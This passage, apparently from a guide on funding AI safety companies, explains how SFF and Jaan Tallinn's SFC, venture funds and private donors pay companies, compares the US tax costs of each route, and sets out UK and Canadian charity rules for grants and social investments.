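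The FTX Future Fund, which Sam Bankman-Fried financed, made grants and investments in 2022, including an investment in HelixNano, a company developing a Covid-19 vaccine. When FTX collapsed that November, the fund's staff resigned and some recipients did not receive money they had expected. A company that relies on a single donor can reduce this risk by asking for cash early or by making sure it can stop the project after each instalment.

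| Funder | Can a company receive money? | Form of support | Main conditions | Example involving a company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Yes, though it prefers nonprofits | Restricted grants and investments | Charitable purpose; PBC form expected for Project Tailwind | Training grants to Conjecture |
| Foresight Institute | Yes | Grants | Company must justify its need for a grant | Unclear |
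| Long-Term Future Fund | Unclear | Small grants | Focus on individuals and new projects | Unclear |
| Manifund | Unclear | Grants | Public process; regrantors choose projects | Unclear |
| Schmidt Sciences | Unclear | Grants | Research lasting one to three years | Unclear |
| AI Safety Fund | Yes, in principle | Grants | Independent safety research | Unclear |
| OpenAI Foundation | Not in its first open programme | Grants | US nonprofits only in that programme | None in that programme |
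| FTX Future Fund (closed) | Yes | Grants and investments | Work to improve the long-term future | Investment in HelixNano |

### Is the law the main obstacle?

Coefficient Giving's policies suggest that the law does not stop charities from funding companies, though a founder whom several charities have turned down might conclude that it does. In one call for proposals, Coefficient Giving expects companies to be public benefit corporations. In another it set companies a higher bar, and in a third it expected grants to them to be rare. US tax law did not change between these calls, so the differences must come mostly from choices within the organisation.

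Many start-ups want general support or grants for closed products, and charity law is an obstacle to both. When a grant funds a separate research project with published results, the law mainly adds work.

A shortage of staff time is the explanation with the most direct support. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on expanding its impact. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* argues that dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance within several years, but very few advisers can find and vet opportunities. The post was recruiting for Coefficient Giving's AI teams, so its author had a reason to stress the shortage.

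Busy grantmakers tend to favour proposals that need less work. Twelve days after the first conversation, Coefficient Giving approved an initial $10 million for a new institute that will encourage mathematicians to work on AI safety. In the earlier example, a foundation's first grant to a company took 60 hours of extra staff time, or about a week and a half for one person. That is a small expense on a large grant, but it would considerably delay a funder trying to move this quickly.

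The forecasting call offers some further support for the staff-time explanation. It set the same higher bar for individuals as for companies. Individuals have no shareholders who might profit, but like companies they can require more checks than an established charity. Staff time cannot be the whole explanation, though, because Coefficient Giving is now investing in companies, which often takes more work than making a grant.

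**A preference for open results** also favours nonprofits. In the forecasting call, Coefficient Giving gave preference to researchers who planned to make the results of their tests of AI models' reasoning easily accessible, for example on a dedicated website. A company can accept such terms, as the example company does, but many need to keep some of their work secret.

How much reason a funder has to insist on publication depends on how it expects the work to help. Open Philanthropy accepted secrecy from Impossible Foods because the company could spare animals by selling more plant-based food, whether or not competitors knew its recipes. A monitoring company might likewise reduce harm by selling its product. An interpretability project helps mainly if other researchers can use its findings, so its funder has more reason to insist on publication.

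Venture capital is another source of money for safety companies. *Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund* describes a fund that invests $100,000 in safety start-ups through a SAFE, a contract that usually turns into shares when the company next raises money. The agreement has a valuation cap of $10 million, at which the fund would receive about 1% of the company. A few companies can raise much more, as Goodfire did in its $150 million round.

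A charity's money adds little if investors would pay for the same work. Foresight requires companies to justify their need for a grant, and Coefficient Giving offers to refer companies to investors. Both practices are consistent with this concern. The concern doesn't apply to the example company's interpretability project, which investors don't want to fund. Companies can make a stronger case for a grant by showing which parts of their work have no commercial backer.

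Conflicts of interest better explain funders' caution about owning shares than their caution about making grants. A funder that owns part of a safety company could profit from a law requiring businesses to buy the company's product, and critics could then question the funder's policy work. Giving the shares to AMF addresses this conflict. A research grant doesn't create the conflict, because the funder receives no shares.

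Manifund's founder, Chen (2026), suspects in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* that major safety donors such as Dustin Moskovitz are heavily exposed to the value of AI companies. If so, they have a conflict of interest, because they might lose money when research they fund leads to tighter limits on AI. That conflict could affect their support for a nonprofit evaluator as much as for a company, so it does not explain a preference for nonprofits.

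A list of grants does not show how often funders turn companies down. If few companies apply, even a funder that treats them the same as other applicants will make few grants to them. Funders could make this clearer by publishing the number of applications and awards for each type of organisation, along with the reasons for rejection.

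## Paying companies with money outside charity law

A donor whose DAF sponsor refuses to pay the example company can still pay it with their own money. They could also fund a closed monitoring product that a charity probably could not. The donor would not need a charitable purpose, a formal inquiry or annual reports, but would usually pay far more tax.

### What private money can do

An individual can give the company $2 million for general running costs or for research it will keep secret. A donor who already owns 36% of the company can fund it without self-dealing, and can buy as many more shares as the other owners will sell. The donor could also use the hybrid Hobbhahn described, paying now and deciding later whether the money is a gift or buys shares. Ordinary contract, securities and lobbying laws still apply, and the company normally counts a grant as income, whoever pays it.

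A wealthy donor can use an LLC to employ staff and sign agreements. Federal income tax law usually disregards an LLC with a single owner, so the owner pays the same tax as if they had made the payment personally. Some donors run an LLC alongside a charity. In 2004, eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and his wife, Pam, set up Omidyar Network as an LLC paired with a foundation, so that one team could invest in companies and make grants.

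A PBC can also pay companies, but it is a separate taxpayer. If a donor gave a PBC $2 million to pass on to a company, the IRS might treat the money as the PBC's income and not allow a deduction for the onward grant. The PBC would then owe 21% of it in tax, or $420,000. The documents should therefore show whether the money belongs to the donor or the PBC.

### The tax cost for a US donor

Many potential donors, such as the AI company staff described earlier, hold shares rather than cash. A founder may have paid almost nothing for their shares, so nearly the whole sale price would be taxable gain. The top federal rate on gains from shares held for more than a year is 23.8%, which combines a 20% capital gains tax with a 3.8% tax on investment income.

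To have $2 million left after tax, the founder must sell $2 million ÷ (1 − 0.238), or about $2.62 million of shares. The founder pays about $625,000 in tax and gets no charitable deduction for the payment to the company. A Californian who also paid the state's top rate of 13.3% would have to sell about $3.18 million.

Suppose the founder has $10 million of income in 2026 and instead gives $2 million of listed shares to a DAF that year. Nobody owes tax on the gain. Under rules that took effect in 2026, donors can deduct only the part of their gifts above 0.5% of income, which is $50,000 here. Each dollar deducted saves top-rate taxpayers at most 35 cents. The founder could therefore deduct $1.95 million, which would save $682,500 in tax.

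| | Personal payment to the company | Gift of shares to a DAF |
|---|---|---|
| Shares used | $2.62 million | $2 million |
| Federal tax on the gain | $625,000 | $0 |
| Tax saved by the deduction | $0 | $682,500 |
| Shares used, less tax saved | $2.62 million | $1.32 million |
| Who decides whether the company gets $2 million | The donor | The sponsor |

The personal payment costs the founder about $1.3 million more. The gap is smaller for donors with less income, because donors can deduct gifts of appreciated shares to a DAF only up to 30% of their income each year. A founder with $1 million of income could deduct $300,000 a year and carry the rest forward for five years, so some of the deduction would expire unused. Even a donor who could use none of the deduction would avoid the $625,000 tax on the gain by giving the shares to a DAF.

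A donor with several holdings can reduce the cost by choosing which shares to sell. Shares bought for 80% of their current value produce a much smaller gain, so selling $2.1 million of them would leave $2 million for the company. The donor could then keep the founder's shares for gifts to charity. Employees often have smaller gains than founders because they paid income tax on their shares when they received them.

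**Gift tax.** Treasury regulations generally treat a gift to a company as a gift to its shareholders, in proportion to their holdings. If the example company received a $2 million gift, the two founders, who own 60%, would be treated as receiving $1.2 million of it. The tax does not apply to an arm's-length business deal made without any intention to give. A donor could argue that paying for a promise of published research is such a deal, but this is uncertain enough that the donor would need a lawyer. In 2026 a US donor can give away $15 million over a lifetime before owing gift tax, so many donors would only have to report the gift. A donor who had used up that allowance could owe 40% of the $2 million, or $800,000.

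Individuals who fund a company get better tax treatment if they buy shares than if they donate. If the founder bought 10% of the example company for $2 million, and that was a fair price, the purchase would not be a gift. If the company later failed, the founder could set the $2 million loss against other capital gains and save up to $476,000 in tax, whereas a grant that produced nothing would save no tax.

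If the company sold for $150 million instead, the founder would gain $13 million before any dilution. The founder might owe no federal tax on that gain if they had bought new shares directly from the company, held them for at least five years, and met the other conditions of a tax break for small businesses. One condition is that the company's gross assets did not exceed $75 million when it issued the shares. A donor willing to own part of the company therefore has a tax reason to invest rather than make a grant, although an investment dilutes the existing owners.

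### How Jaan Tallinn's money reaches companies

The best-documented payments of private money to AI safety companies come from Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype. The US tax calculation above may matter much less to him, since a US deduction has no value to someone who owes no US income tax.

Tallinn relies on two organisations with similar names. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which describes itself as a "virtual fund", collects applications and recommends grants. Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC) is a PBC that pays companies, and its primary client is Tallinn. Money for charities mostly goes through DAFs, including one in SFF's name at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. The foundation could also legally pay companies if it exercised expenditure responsibility, but paying them through SFC avoids that requirement.

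The Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) grant rounds have grown from about $2 million in late 2019, according to its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, to an expected $63.64 million in the 2026 main round. SFF calls its method the S-Process, short for "simulation process". Outside assessors, called recommenders, estimate how useful each additional dollar would be to each applicant. The funder similarly estimates the value of deferring to each recommender. Software combines these estimates into suggested grants, which the funder can adjust.

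The method favours applicants that at least one recommender is keen to fund, even if others disagree. In 2025, SFF recommended $667,000 for Ovelle Bio, a biotechnology company, although at least two recommenders publicly opposed the award.

### A two-page letter instead of a foundation agreement

SFC's published template for grants to companies, *Grant Funding Award*, has a short cover letter, five numbered terms and a bank form. The table compares it with the agreement and procedure a private foundation would need.

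| Subject | Foundation using expenditure responsibility | SFC's template |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | A specific charitable purpose | Any purpose that SFC writes in |
| Change of purpose | Only to another charitable purpose | Allowed with SFC's prior written consent |
| Separate fund for the money | Required | No term |
| Reports | At least once a year, on spending and progress | Whatever SFC lists, "if any" |
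| Records and access to the books | Required | No term |
| Repayment of misused money | Required | No term |
| Lobbying and elections | Banned with grant money | No term |
| Claims against the funder | Parties may agree terms | Company must protect Tallinn and SFC from claims over its business |
| Transfer of the grant | Parties may agree terms | Company may not assign it |
| Governing law | Parties may choose | California |

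The purpose clause is the only real control on spending, and SFC has much more freedom in enforcing it than a foundation has. If the company charged $300,000 of product work to its research grant, as in the earlier example, SFC could demand the money back, renegotiate or do nothing, and would owe no excise tax whichever it chose. But to recover the $300,000, SFC would have to rely on general contract law, because the template contains no promise to repay.

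The template doesn't require publication either. A donor who wanted public results could add one page with a publication deadline and an open licence, and would be wise to include a repayment clause.

The current letter states that the money comes from Tallinn and that SFC is only transferring it. An earlier version of the *Grant Funding Award* did not name him. SFC may have added this statement partly to show that the grant is not its own income, though the letter gives no reason for the change.

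### Which companies can apply, and how long it takes

SFF can recommend grants to companies in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. For companies elsewhere, it may ask for stricter commitments to open-source development or other legal restrictions, so that the spending looks responsible by the standards of "US charity laws and norms". Charity law therefore influences SFF's terms even when Tallinn funds the grant with his own money.

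The SFF rules for 2026 also require all intellectual property to be released under open licences by default, except for things such as tamper-evident components, which might work less well if their designs were public. It isn't clear whether this requirement covers every grant to a company, because the exception suggests that SFF had hardware projects in mind, and SFC's template includes no such term.

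A company must already be incorporated and have its own bank account. SFF decides case by case whether to recommend a grant or an investment. A round takes about six to eight months from launch to recommendations. SFC then does due diligence on companies, including background checks, which can take another one to three months. Charities usually receive their money within about 20 business days, although checks by a DAF sponsor can add one to three months. A company may wait longer than a charity in the same round, so private money is not always faster.

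According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF's Speculation Grants Program*, about 40 trusted individuals called speculators can also approve grants between rounds, sometimes within a week of an application. A speculator typically has a budget of $400,000, which would cover a fifth of the example project. SFF subtracts the early grant from any larger amount the next round recommends, but the applicant keeps the full early grant if the round recommends less.

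Speculators have a reason to choose carefully, because after each round SFF raises or lowers their budgets according to how highly the recommenders value the grants the speculators approved. This checks a speculator's judgement at the time of the grant, but not what the company later does with the money. SFF generally does not track recipients after a grant, and leaves any reporting requirements to whoever pays.

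### The 2024 hardware round

Funders with different legal constraints can share a list of recipients, as they did in a small round that SFF ran in 2024. The round was on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", devices built into or around AI chips that could help countries or companies check that others are keeping agreements about AI. The funders were Tallinn; the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a charity that Tallinn co-founded; and Blake Borgeson, a co-founder of the drug company Recursion.

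The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) lists these recommendations:

| Recipient | Tallinn | FLI | Borgeson | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodo Design Ltd. | $1,094,000 | $0 | $135,000 | $1,229,000 |
| Earendil, LLC (two awards) | $1,229,000 | $0 | $113,000 | $1,342,000 |
| TamperSec, Inc. | $376,000 | $0 | $85,000 | $461,000 |
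| **All companies** | **$2,699,000** | **$0** | **$333,000** | **$3,032,000** |
| **Universities and nonprofits** | **$0** | **$1,000,000** | **$67,000** | **$1,067,000** |

The three companies received about 74% of the $4.1 million. Tallinn funded only these companies, FLI funded none of them, and Borgeson contributed to every award. The split between Tallinn and FLI is probably deliberate, but SFF does not explain it.

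Charity law plausibly explains FLI's choices, since paying a university takes a charity less work than paying a company and raises fewer questions about private benefit. The law can't explain why Tallinn gave nothing to the universities, because he was free to fund them too. He and FLI may have divided the list so that FLI funded the universities, which a charity can pay more easily, and he funded the companies. FLI may also have simply preferred academic research. Borgeson's awards fit the legal explanation if he paid personally, but SFF does not specify what account or organisation he used.

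Whatever the reason for the split, the round suggests a practical way to fund the example company's project. A university could receive charitable money to check the results independently, while a private donor paid the company's own researchers. Each payment would need its own agreement, and the university's work would have to make sense as a charitable project on its own.

### Later awards to companies

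Companies have received a much smaller share of SFF's general rounds. A recipient's name doesn't reliably show its legal form. METR, the nonprofit evaluator, is formally Model Evaluation and Threat Research, Inc., while Oath Technologies is due to receive $2.98 million through Convergent Research, a nonprofit. The table includes only recipients that appear to be companies and combines money from different funders.

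| Round | Company | Award | Purpose given by SFF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Metaculus, Inc. | $750,000 | General support |
| 2025 | Ulyssean PBC | $186,000 | General support |
| 2025 | Augur LLC | $160,000 | General support |
| 2025 | Seldon Labs, PBC | $53,000 | General support |
| 2026 | TamperSec, Inc. | $598,000 | Hardware security for AI verification and protecting model weights |
| 2026 | Ulyssean PBC | $338,000 | AI verification and security tools |
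| 2026 | Apollo Research PBC | $315,000 | AI scheming and governance work |

The four 2025 awards total $1.15 million, about 3% of the $34.33 million listed in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). This total overstates the money for safety research, because Metaculus runs forecasts on many subjects besides AI. The table leaves out Ovelle Bio, whose work is not about AI. It also leaves out Mindstream Project, Panoplia Laboratories and Zig Zag Technology, whose legal forms are unclear and whose awards total $190,000.

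The three 2026 awards total $1.25 million, or about 2% of that year's main round. Authensor, AuthorBot and Goodheart Labs may also be companies, which would add $365,000 to the total. Pronomos Capital Management, an investment firm, received $250,000 for work on self-governing jurisdictions, which is not directly related to AI safety.

Dustin Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a funder in 2026 and accounts for $876,000 of the $1.25 million. SFF's list names him but not the legal entity that will pay. If the money comes from a private foundation or a DAF, someone will have to exercise expenditure responsibility.

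SFF's stated purposes also became narrower. In 2025 it recommended general support for Ulyssean, but in 2026 it named the work it wanted to support. A charity providing the money would need such a restriction. Moskovitz's arrival as a funder can't fully explain the change, though, because SFF also named specific purposes for Pronomos and Goodheart Labs, which only Tallinn is funding.

A recipient's legal form affects how funding reaches it, as Apollo's awards show. In 2024, when Apollo was still a sponsored project, SFF recommended $251,000 for it through Rethink Priorities, a charity. In 2026, SFF recommended money for the new company directly.

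SFF's Initiative Committee can also fund a company that has not applied, and SFC processes these grants. In 2024 the committee recommended general support grants of $700,000 for HitRecord AI Safety Project LLC and $400,000 for Dardalin Ltd, the entity behind Rootclaim, which estimates the probability of competing explanations for disputed events.

No single award to a company in these rounds reached $2 million. The example company would probably need to combine SFF money with another source, or ask for funding for one stage of the project at a time.

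### Safety-minded venture funds

A venture fund pools money from investors, buys shares in young companies and returns the proceeds, usually over about ten years. A safety-focused fund can turn down companies its managers consider dangerous and accept lower returns if its investors agree. It doesn't have to show that each investment serves a charitable purpose. But it would have little reason to pay for the interpretability project, which would produce nothing to sell, unless its managers expected the research to make the whole company more valuable.

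The amounts vary widely. The Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund's standard investment is $100,000, so the example company would need 20 such investors to raise $2 million. Tallinn also invests in start-ups through his own firm, Metaplanet.

Halcyon has both a charity, Halcyon Futures, which makes grants and helps people start new organisations, and a separate fund, Halcyon Ventures, which invests in companies. A pair like this can give a founder a grant for early research and invest once there is a product. It can also direct a project to the side that suits it, so founders need not choose a legal form just to match the funder.

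The arrangement needs safeguards when the charity and a related fund support the same company. Suppose the charity makes a grant to the example company, and the fund owns 10% of the shares. If the grant saves the company $600,000 that it would have spent anyway, the fund's stake gains about $60,000 in value. Fund managers commonly keep 20% of profits, so their eventual share could be $12,000. If the same people control the charity, they would gain personally from its grant.

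The charity can prevent this by refusing to fund companies in the related fund's portfolio, or by leaving those decisions to directors with no interest in the fund. The charity could also own the fund's management company, so that the managers' share of profits returns to charitable work. It would still have to satisfy the private-benefit test, because the fund's outside investors would gain too.

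### When private money is worth the extra cost

For the example project, a US founder with a high income and shares with a low cost basis would do better to use a willing DAF sponsor than to pay personally. The legal work and staff time might cost about $16,000, on the earlier estimate, while paying personally would cost about $1.3 million more in tax. But if a sponsor needed six months to write a policy on grants to companies, and the company would have to dismiss its researchers in the meantime, the founder might reasonably pay for the first few months personally and use the DAF for the rest.

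Private money is more useful for work that a charity could not easily support. It also suits donors who have already used all the deductions they can. For them, the main tax cost comes from any shares they sell.

An organised funder may still refuse grants that charity law doesn't prevent it from making. Oliver Habryka, who helped build the S-Process, complains in the *podcast austin and oli on funding and incubating projects* that SFF has been "risk averse and opinionated" about the grants it allows. He attributes this to the small board that runs it. Habryka also leads Lightcone Infrastructure, which receives SFF money, so he knows the process well but has an interest in how it works.

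Private funding can also disappear more easily. Money in a DAF must stay in charitable use, whereas a donor who has only announced plans to give can change their mind or lose the money. Chen suspects that Tallinn, like Moskovitz, is financially exposed to AI companies, and asks how likely it is that the leading developers will lose some 80% of their value within two years. In such a crash, a safety company might lose its donor and its investors at the same time.

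Donors who take no tax deduction can argue that the public has less right to supervise their spending, since taxpayers have not subsidised it. This argument is good when the concern is waste, but weaker when a donor pays a company to evaluate AI models, because other people may rely on the results and need to know who funded them.

SFF discloses more than a private donor has to, including recipients, amounts and some disagreements among recommenders. But three of its twelve recommenders in 2025 remained anonymous, which makes it harder for outsiders to check for conflicts of interest. SFF also does not publish what companies achieved with the money. Its 2026 list shows that Tallinn and Moskovitz, who have both invested in Anthropic, are funding Apollo, a company that tests leading AI models. If they had paid Apollo privately, neither would normally have had to disclose it. A company that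 evaluates AI developers can disclose such funding itself by publishing a list of its funders and any stakes they hold in the developers it tests.

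## The rules in the United Kingdom and Canada

Charities in the United Kingdom and Canada can also pay the example company. Both countries' rules leave more to the judgement of a charity's trustees (its board) than the US rules for private foundations do. UK law lets a charity seek both a profit and a charitable result from the same investment.

### Grants by UK charities

The Charity Commission regulates charities in England and Wales, while Scotland and Northern Ireland have their own regulators. Under the Commission's guidance, *Making grants to charities and other organisations*, a charity can usually fund a for-profit company unless the charity's governing document forbids it. The guidance applies whether the charity's money comes from one family or from thousands of donors.

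The grant must further the charity's own purposes. A charity that exists to advance science could pay for the interpretability project, but one that exists to relieve poverty in Wales could not, however good the research. When a charity funds a company, it must restrict the grant to work that furthers the charity's purposes. The grant may cover staff, rent and even improvements to the company's technology if these help the charity achieve its aims, but, as in the US, it cannot be general support.

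Any private benefit must be incidental, so both the kind of benefit and its size must be no more than "a necessary result or by-product" of the charity's work. This is close to the US test. Six months' private use of the results would be hard to justify as necessary, so the 60-day publication deadline would strengthen the case that the benefit is incidental in the UK too.

Trustees must make appropriate checks on the company before paying it, and do more checks when the risks are higher. The Charity Commission regards all grants to non-charities as higher risk, because the recipients don't have to follow charity law or work for the public benefit. It also advises trustees not to delegate novel or high-risk decisions, so the full board should probably decide on a charity's first grant to an AI company.

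The charity should then set out in writing what the money is for, how it will monitor the work, and what happens if the company breaks the terms. It can choose how to monitor the work, such as by asking for invoices or paying in instalments after progress reports. If the company misuses the money, the trustees must act immediately and may have to report it to the Commission.

This guidance dates from June 2026. The Charity Commission's *Regulator publishes new guidelines on grant-making* announced that charities must have a written agreement "in all cases". The law firm Withers' *Charity Commission issues new grant making guidance* (2026) calls this disproportionate for small gifts to well-known appeals. The objection hardly applies to a $2 million grant to a company, since any careful charity would want a contract for a grant like that.

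Charities in England and Wales reported £17.84 billion of grants in 2024, including £12 billion to other charities, according to the Charity Commission. Grants to recipients that are not charities are therefore common, but these totals do not show how much went to companies.

### What a mistake would cost

A UK charity that makes a bad grant loses its tax exemption on an equal amount of income, according to *Annex ii* from HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority. HMRC does not charge a separate penalty tax. The main rate of company tax is 25%, according to the UK government's *Corporation Tax rates*, so a charity set up as a company could owe $500,000 if the whole $2 million turned out to be non-charitable spending. A charitable trust would pay at different rates.

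The tax bill also depends on the charity's income. Suppose it has $1.5 million of income that would be taxable without the exemption, such as interest and rent, and $500,000 of gifts that would not be taxable anyway. It would lose the exemption on the $1.5 million and owe $375,000. Without those gifts, the remaining $500,000 of spending would count against the previous year's income and could add $125,000 in tax. HMRC can carry excess spending back up to six years.

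Because the example company is in Delaware, a UK charity would also have to show HMRC that it took reasonable steps to ensure that the company would use the money for purposes that are charitable under UK law. In HMRC's example of a £250,000 grant for a school building abroad, it would expect a detailed project plan, payments tied to targets, regular reviews, and a right to recover the money if the project failed. The charity should do at least as much for $2 million, and should check that it could enforce the agreement in the United States. HMRC's *Detailed tax guidance for charities* (2013) lists a further revision in October 2026 to clarify the checks and records HMRC expects for overseas payments.

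This condition concerns the charity's own steps, so a charity that properly checked and monitored the company should keep its exemption even if the company secretly charged $300,000 of product work to the grant. If the charity found out and still paid the last $500,000 without new safeguards, it would struggle to defend that payment and could owe $125,000.

| The $2 million grant | US private foundation | UK charity |
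|---|---|---|
| Procedure | Expenditure responsibility, with steps set by regulation | Checks, written terms and monitoring in proportion to the risk |
| Separate fund for the money | Required | Not specified, but a sensible term |
| Tax if the whole grant is non-charitable | $400,000 | $500,000 for a charitable company with enough exempt income |
| Further tax if nobody corrects the mistake | $2 million | None |
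| Minimum annual payout | About 5% of assets | None, though HMRC may challenge income left idle |

### Investing for a return and a purpose

In 2016 Parliament amended the Charities Act 2011 to add a power to make "social investments", which trustees make with a view to both directly furthering the charity's purposes and achieving a financial return. Charities created by royal charter or legislation cannot use this power and must rely on their own governing documents. Extra limits apply to permanent endowment, which a charity must normally preserve rather than spend.

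The return can be small. Under the Charity Commission's guidance *Investing charity money* (CC14), the charity need only expect to end up better off than if it had spent the money, so getting back part of the original sum qualifies.

UK trustees making a social investment must have a financial return in view, and it can be an important aim, whereas making money cannot be a significant purpose of a US program-related investment (PRI). Suppose a UK charity paid $2 million for 10% of the example company. If it expected $1.5 million back, the purchase could be a social investment because a grant would return nothing. The purchase could also qualify if the charity expected $3 million back, but a US foundation would find it much harder to defend as a PRI.

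The charitable aim still has to be real. If a charity buys shares only to spend the dividends on grants, they are an ordinary financial investment, as in the US.

Before making a social investment, trustees must consider whether they need advice, consider any advice they take, and satisfy themselves that the investment is in the charity's interests, given both its expected return and its charitable benefit. They must also review the investment from time to time. The Charity Commission advises them to consider costs, the risk of failure and how the charity will exit the investment. They don't have to quantify each kind of benefit. Any gain to the company's other owners must be incidental, necessary, reasonable in amount and in the charity's best interests.

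The Charity Commission used to divide these investments into "programme-related" ones, made mainly for the charity's purposes, and "mixed-motive" ones. It has dropped both terms, but HMRC still uses them. The Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms, points out in *Social Investment by Charities* that the same investment can be programme-related for one charity and purely financial for another, depending largely on the trustees' intentions.

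HMRC's *Annex iii* shows how a charity can justify a low return. In its example, a development charity invests £25,000 in a fair-trade tea business at 2% a year when it could get 5% elsewhere. Its trustees can show that the social benefits would have justified spending £15,000, so HMRC would probably accept the investment. If the charity treats that £15,000 as spent, its £500 annual return is 5% of the remaining £10,000.

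The same reasoning applies to the example company. After dilution and discounting, the 10% stake had an expected value of about $590,000. Trustees who would have granted at least $1.41 million for the research could therefore justify paying $2 million for the shares. They should record that judgement before they invest.

Since April 6, 2026, tax law has also required a charity to make its investments for an "allowable purpose". The main purpose must be to benefit the charity, any other purpose must be incidental, and the investment must not involve tax avoidance by anyone. For example, HMRC would reject a charity's £1 million loan to a private company that had donated the money to the charity, claimed tax relief on the donation, and then claimed more relief on the loan interest. A charity that invests in a donor's AI safety company should expect questions about any similar arrangement.

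HMRC does not approve investments in advance, whereas a US foundation can ask for a private ruling before it commits. If HMRC later rejected the share purchase, it would treat the $2 million as non-charitable spending, and the charity could face the same tax bill as for a failed grant.

### What the *Butler-Sloss* case changed

*Butler-Sloss v Charity Commission* (2022) concerned ordinary financial investments, not social investments. The High Court allowed two charities to exclude investments they considered incompatible with the Paris climate agreement, even though this might reduce their returns.

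The Charity Commission's *Update on investment guidance following Butler-Sloss case* reproduces Mr Justice Green's summary of the law. Trustees must use their investment powers to further the charity's purposes, which they normally do by seeking the best return at a suitable level of risk. If they reasonably believe an investment might conflict with those purposes, they may exclude it after weighing how likely and serious the conflict is against the possible financial cost. They may also consider the risk of losing donors, but they should be careful about excluding investments on purely moral grounds, because supporters may legitimately disagree.

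Lawyers differ on how much the judgment changed the law. The Charity Commission considered that it clarified existing principles without fundamentally altering them. The commentary *Ethical Investment by Charity Trustees* concludes that trustees have broader discretion than people had thought.

An AI safety charity could use this reasoning to keep its endowment out of companies it believes are building dangerous systems. The case is less useful to a charity that wants to buy shares in a safety company at an expected loss. The judge noted that trustees make social investments under separate powers, so such a charity should use the 2016 power instead.

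It is unclear whether any UK charity has made a grant to an AI safety company or invested in one. The Against Malaria Foundation, a UK charity, may come to own shares in such companies because Coefficient Giving has promised to donate them. These would be financial investments, since AI safety is not the charity's purpose. Its trustees would have to consider whether to keep a risky holding in one private company or sell it when they could.

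### Canada's 2022 change

Before the Budget Implementation Act, Canadian charities could give to "qualified donees", mainly other registered charities. They could also pay another organisation to carry out the charity's own activities, but only if they kept continuous direction and control over the work. The Act, which became law on June 23, 2022 according to the Canada Revenue Agency's *Community economic development activities and charitable registration*, also let them make grants for other organisations' own projects.

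Under the Canada Revenue Agency's *Registered charities making grants to non-qualified donees* (2023), a grant must further one of the charity's own charitable purposes. The charity must ensure that the recipient uses the grant exclusively for charitable activities that further such a purpose, and must keep documents that demonstrate both. A foundation whose only stated purpose is to give to qualified donees would have to amend its purposes before making such a grant.

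The agency recommends more checks for riskier grants and warns charities to be especially careful about private benefit when they fund for-profit organisations. It would be concerned, for example, if the recipient did not put profits from the funded work back into the grant's charitable purpose. This is another reason to keep the interpretability project separate from the company's commercial software.

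For a $2 million grant, the Canada Revenue Agency would expect a formal agreement, detailed reports and probably instalments. The company should track the money separately but would not need a separate bank account. The charity would have to disclose the company's name, the purpose and the amount on a public return. If the charity broke the rules, the agency could respond with anything from an education letter to cancelling the charity's registration.

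Donors have less influence in Canada than in the United States. A Canadian charity can lose its registration if it accepts a gift on the condition that it pass the money to a particular company. The Canada Revenue Agency told the lawyer Mark Blumberg that the donor to a donor-advised fund could state a preference for a programme but not name the organisation that should get the grant. A Canadian engineer could therefore suggest "interpretability research" but could not recommend the example company by name, as an American could.

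Blumberg (2024), in *Q&A from CRA about Grants to Grantees under the Qualifying Disbursement Rules*, advises charities to avoid the new kind of grant unless it is absolutely necessary. Courts have said little about it, and he finds that using it can add three to six months to the agency's review of a charity's registration or change of purposes. The older method avoids the ban on directed gifts because the work is the charity's own. But the charity would have to direct the company's research throughout, which might suit neither of them.

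### When a US foundation funds a British company

If the example company were in London, a US foundation could still fund it by exercising expenditure responsibility. Foundations can sometimes avoid that procedure for a foreign charity by getting written professional advice that the charity is equivalent to a US public charity, but a for-profit company cannot qualify as equivalent. The research must have a charitable purpose under US law. The Charity Commission would have no role because neither party is a UK charity.

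The agreement should also name the currency, specify who bears the exchange-rate risk, and let the foundation enforce its rights in an English court. The foundation should check the company and its owners against US sanctions lists.

Where the researchers work can affect US tax. A US charity can generally pay a foreign company for public-interest research done abroad without withholding tax. If one of the three researchers worked in San Francisco for a year, the foundation might have to withhold 30% of the roughly $217,000 budgeted for that work, or about $65,000, unless a tax treaty or another exemption applied. The company should tell the foundation before it moves any work to the United States.

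If the foundation bought shares instead, the rules on PRIs and business holdings would apply just as they do to an American company.
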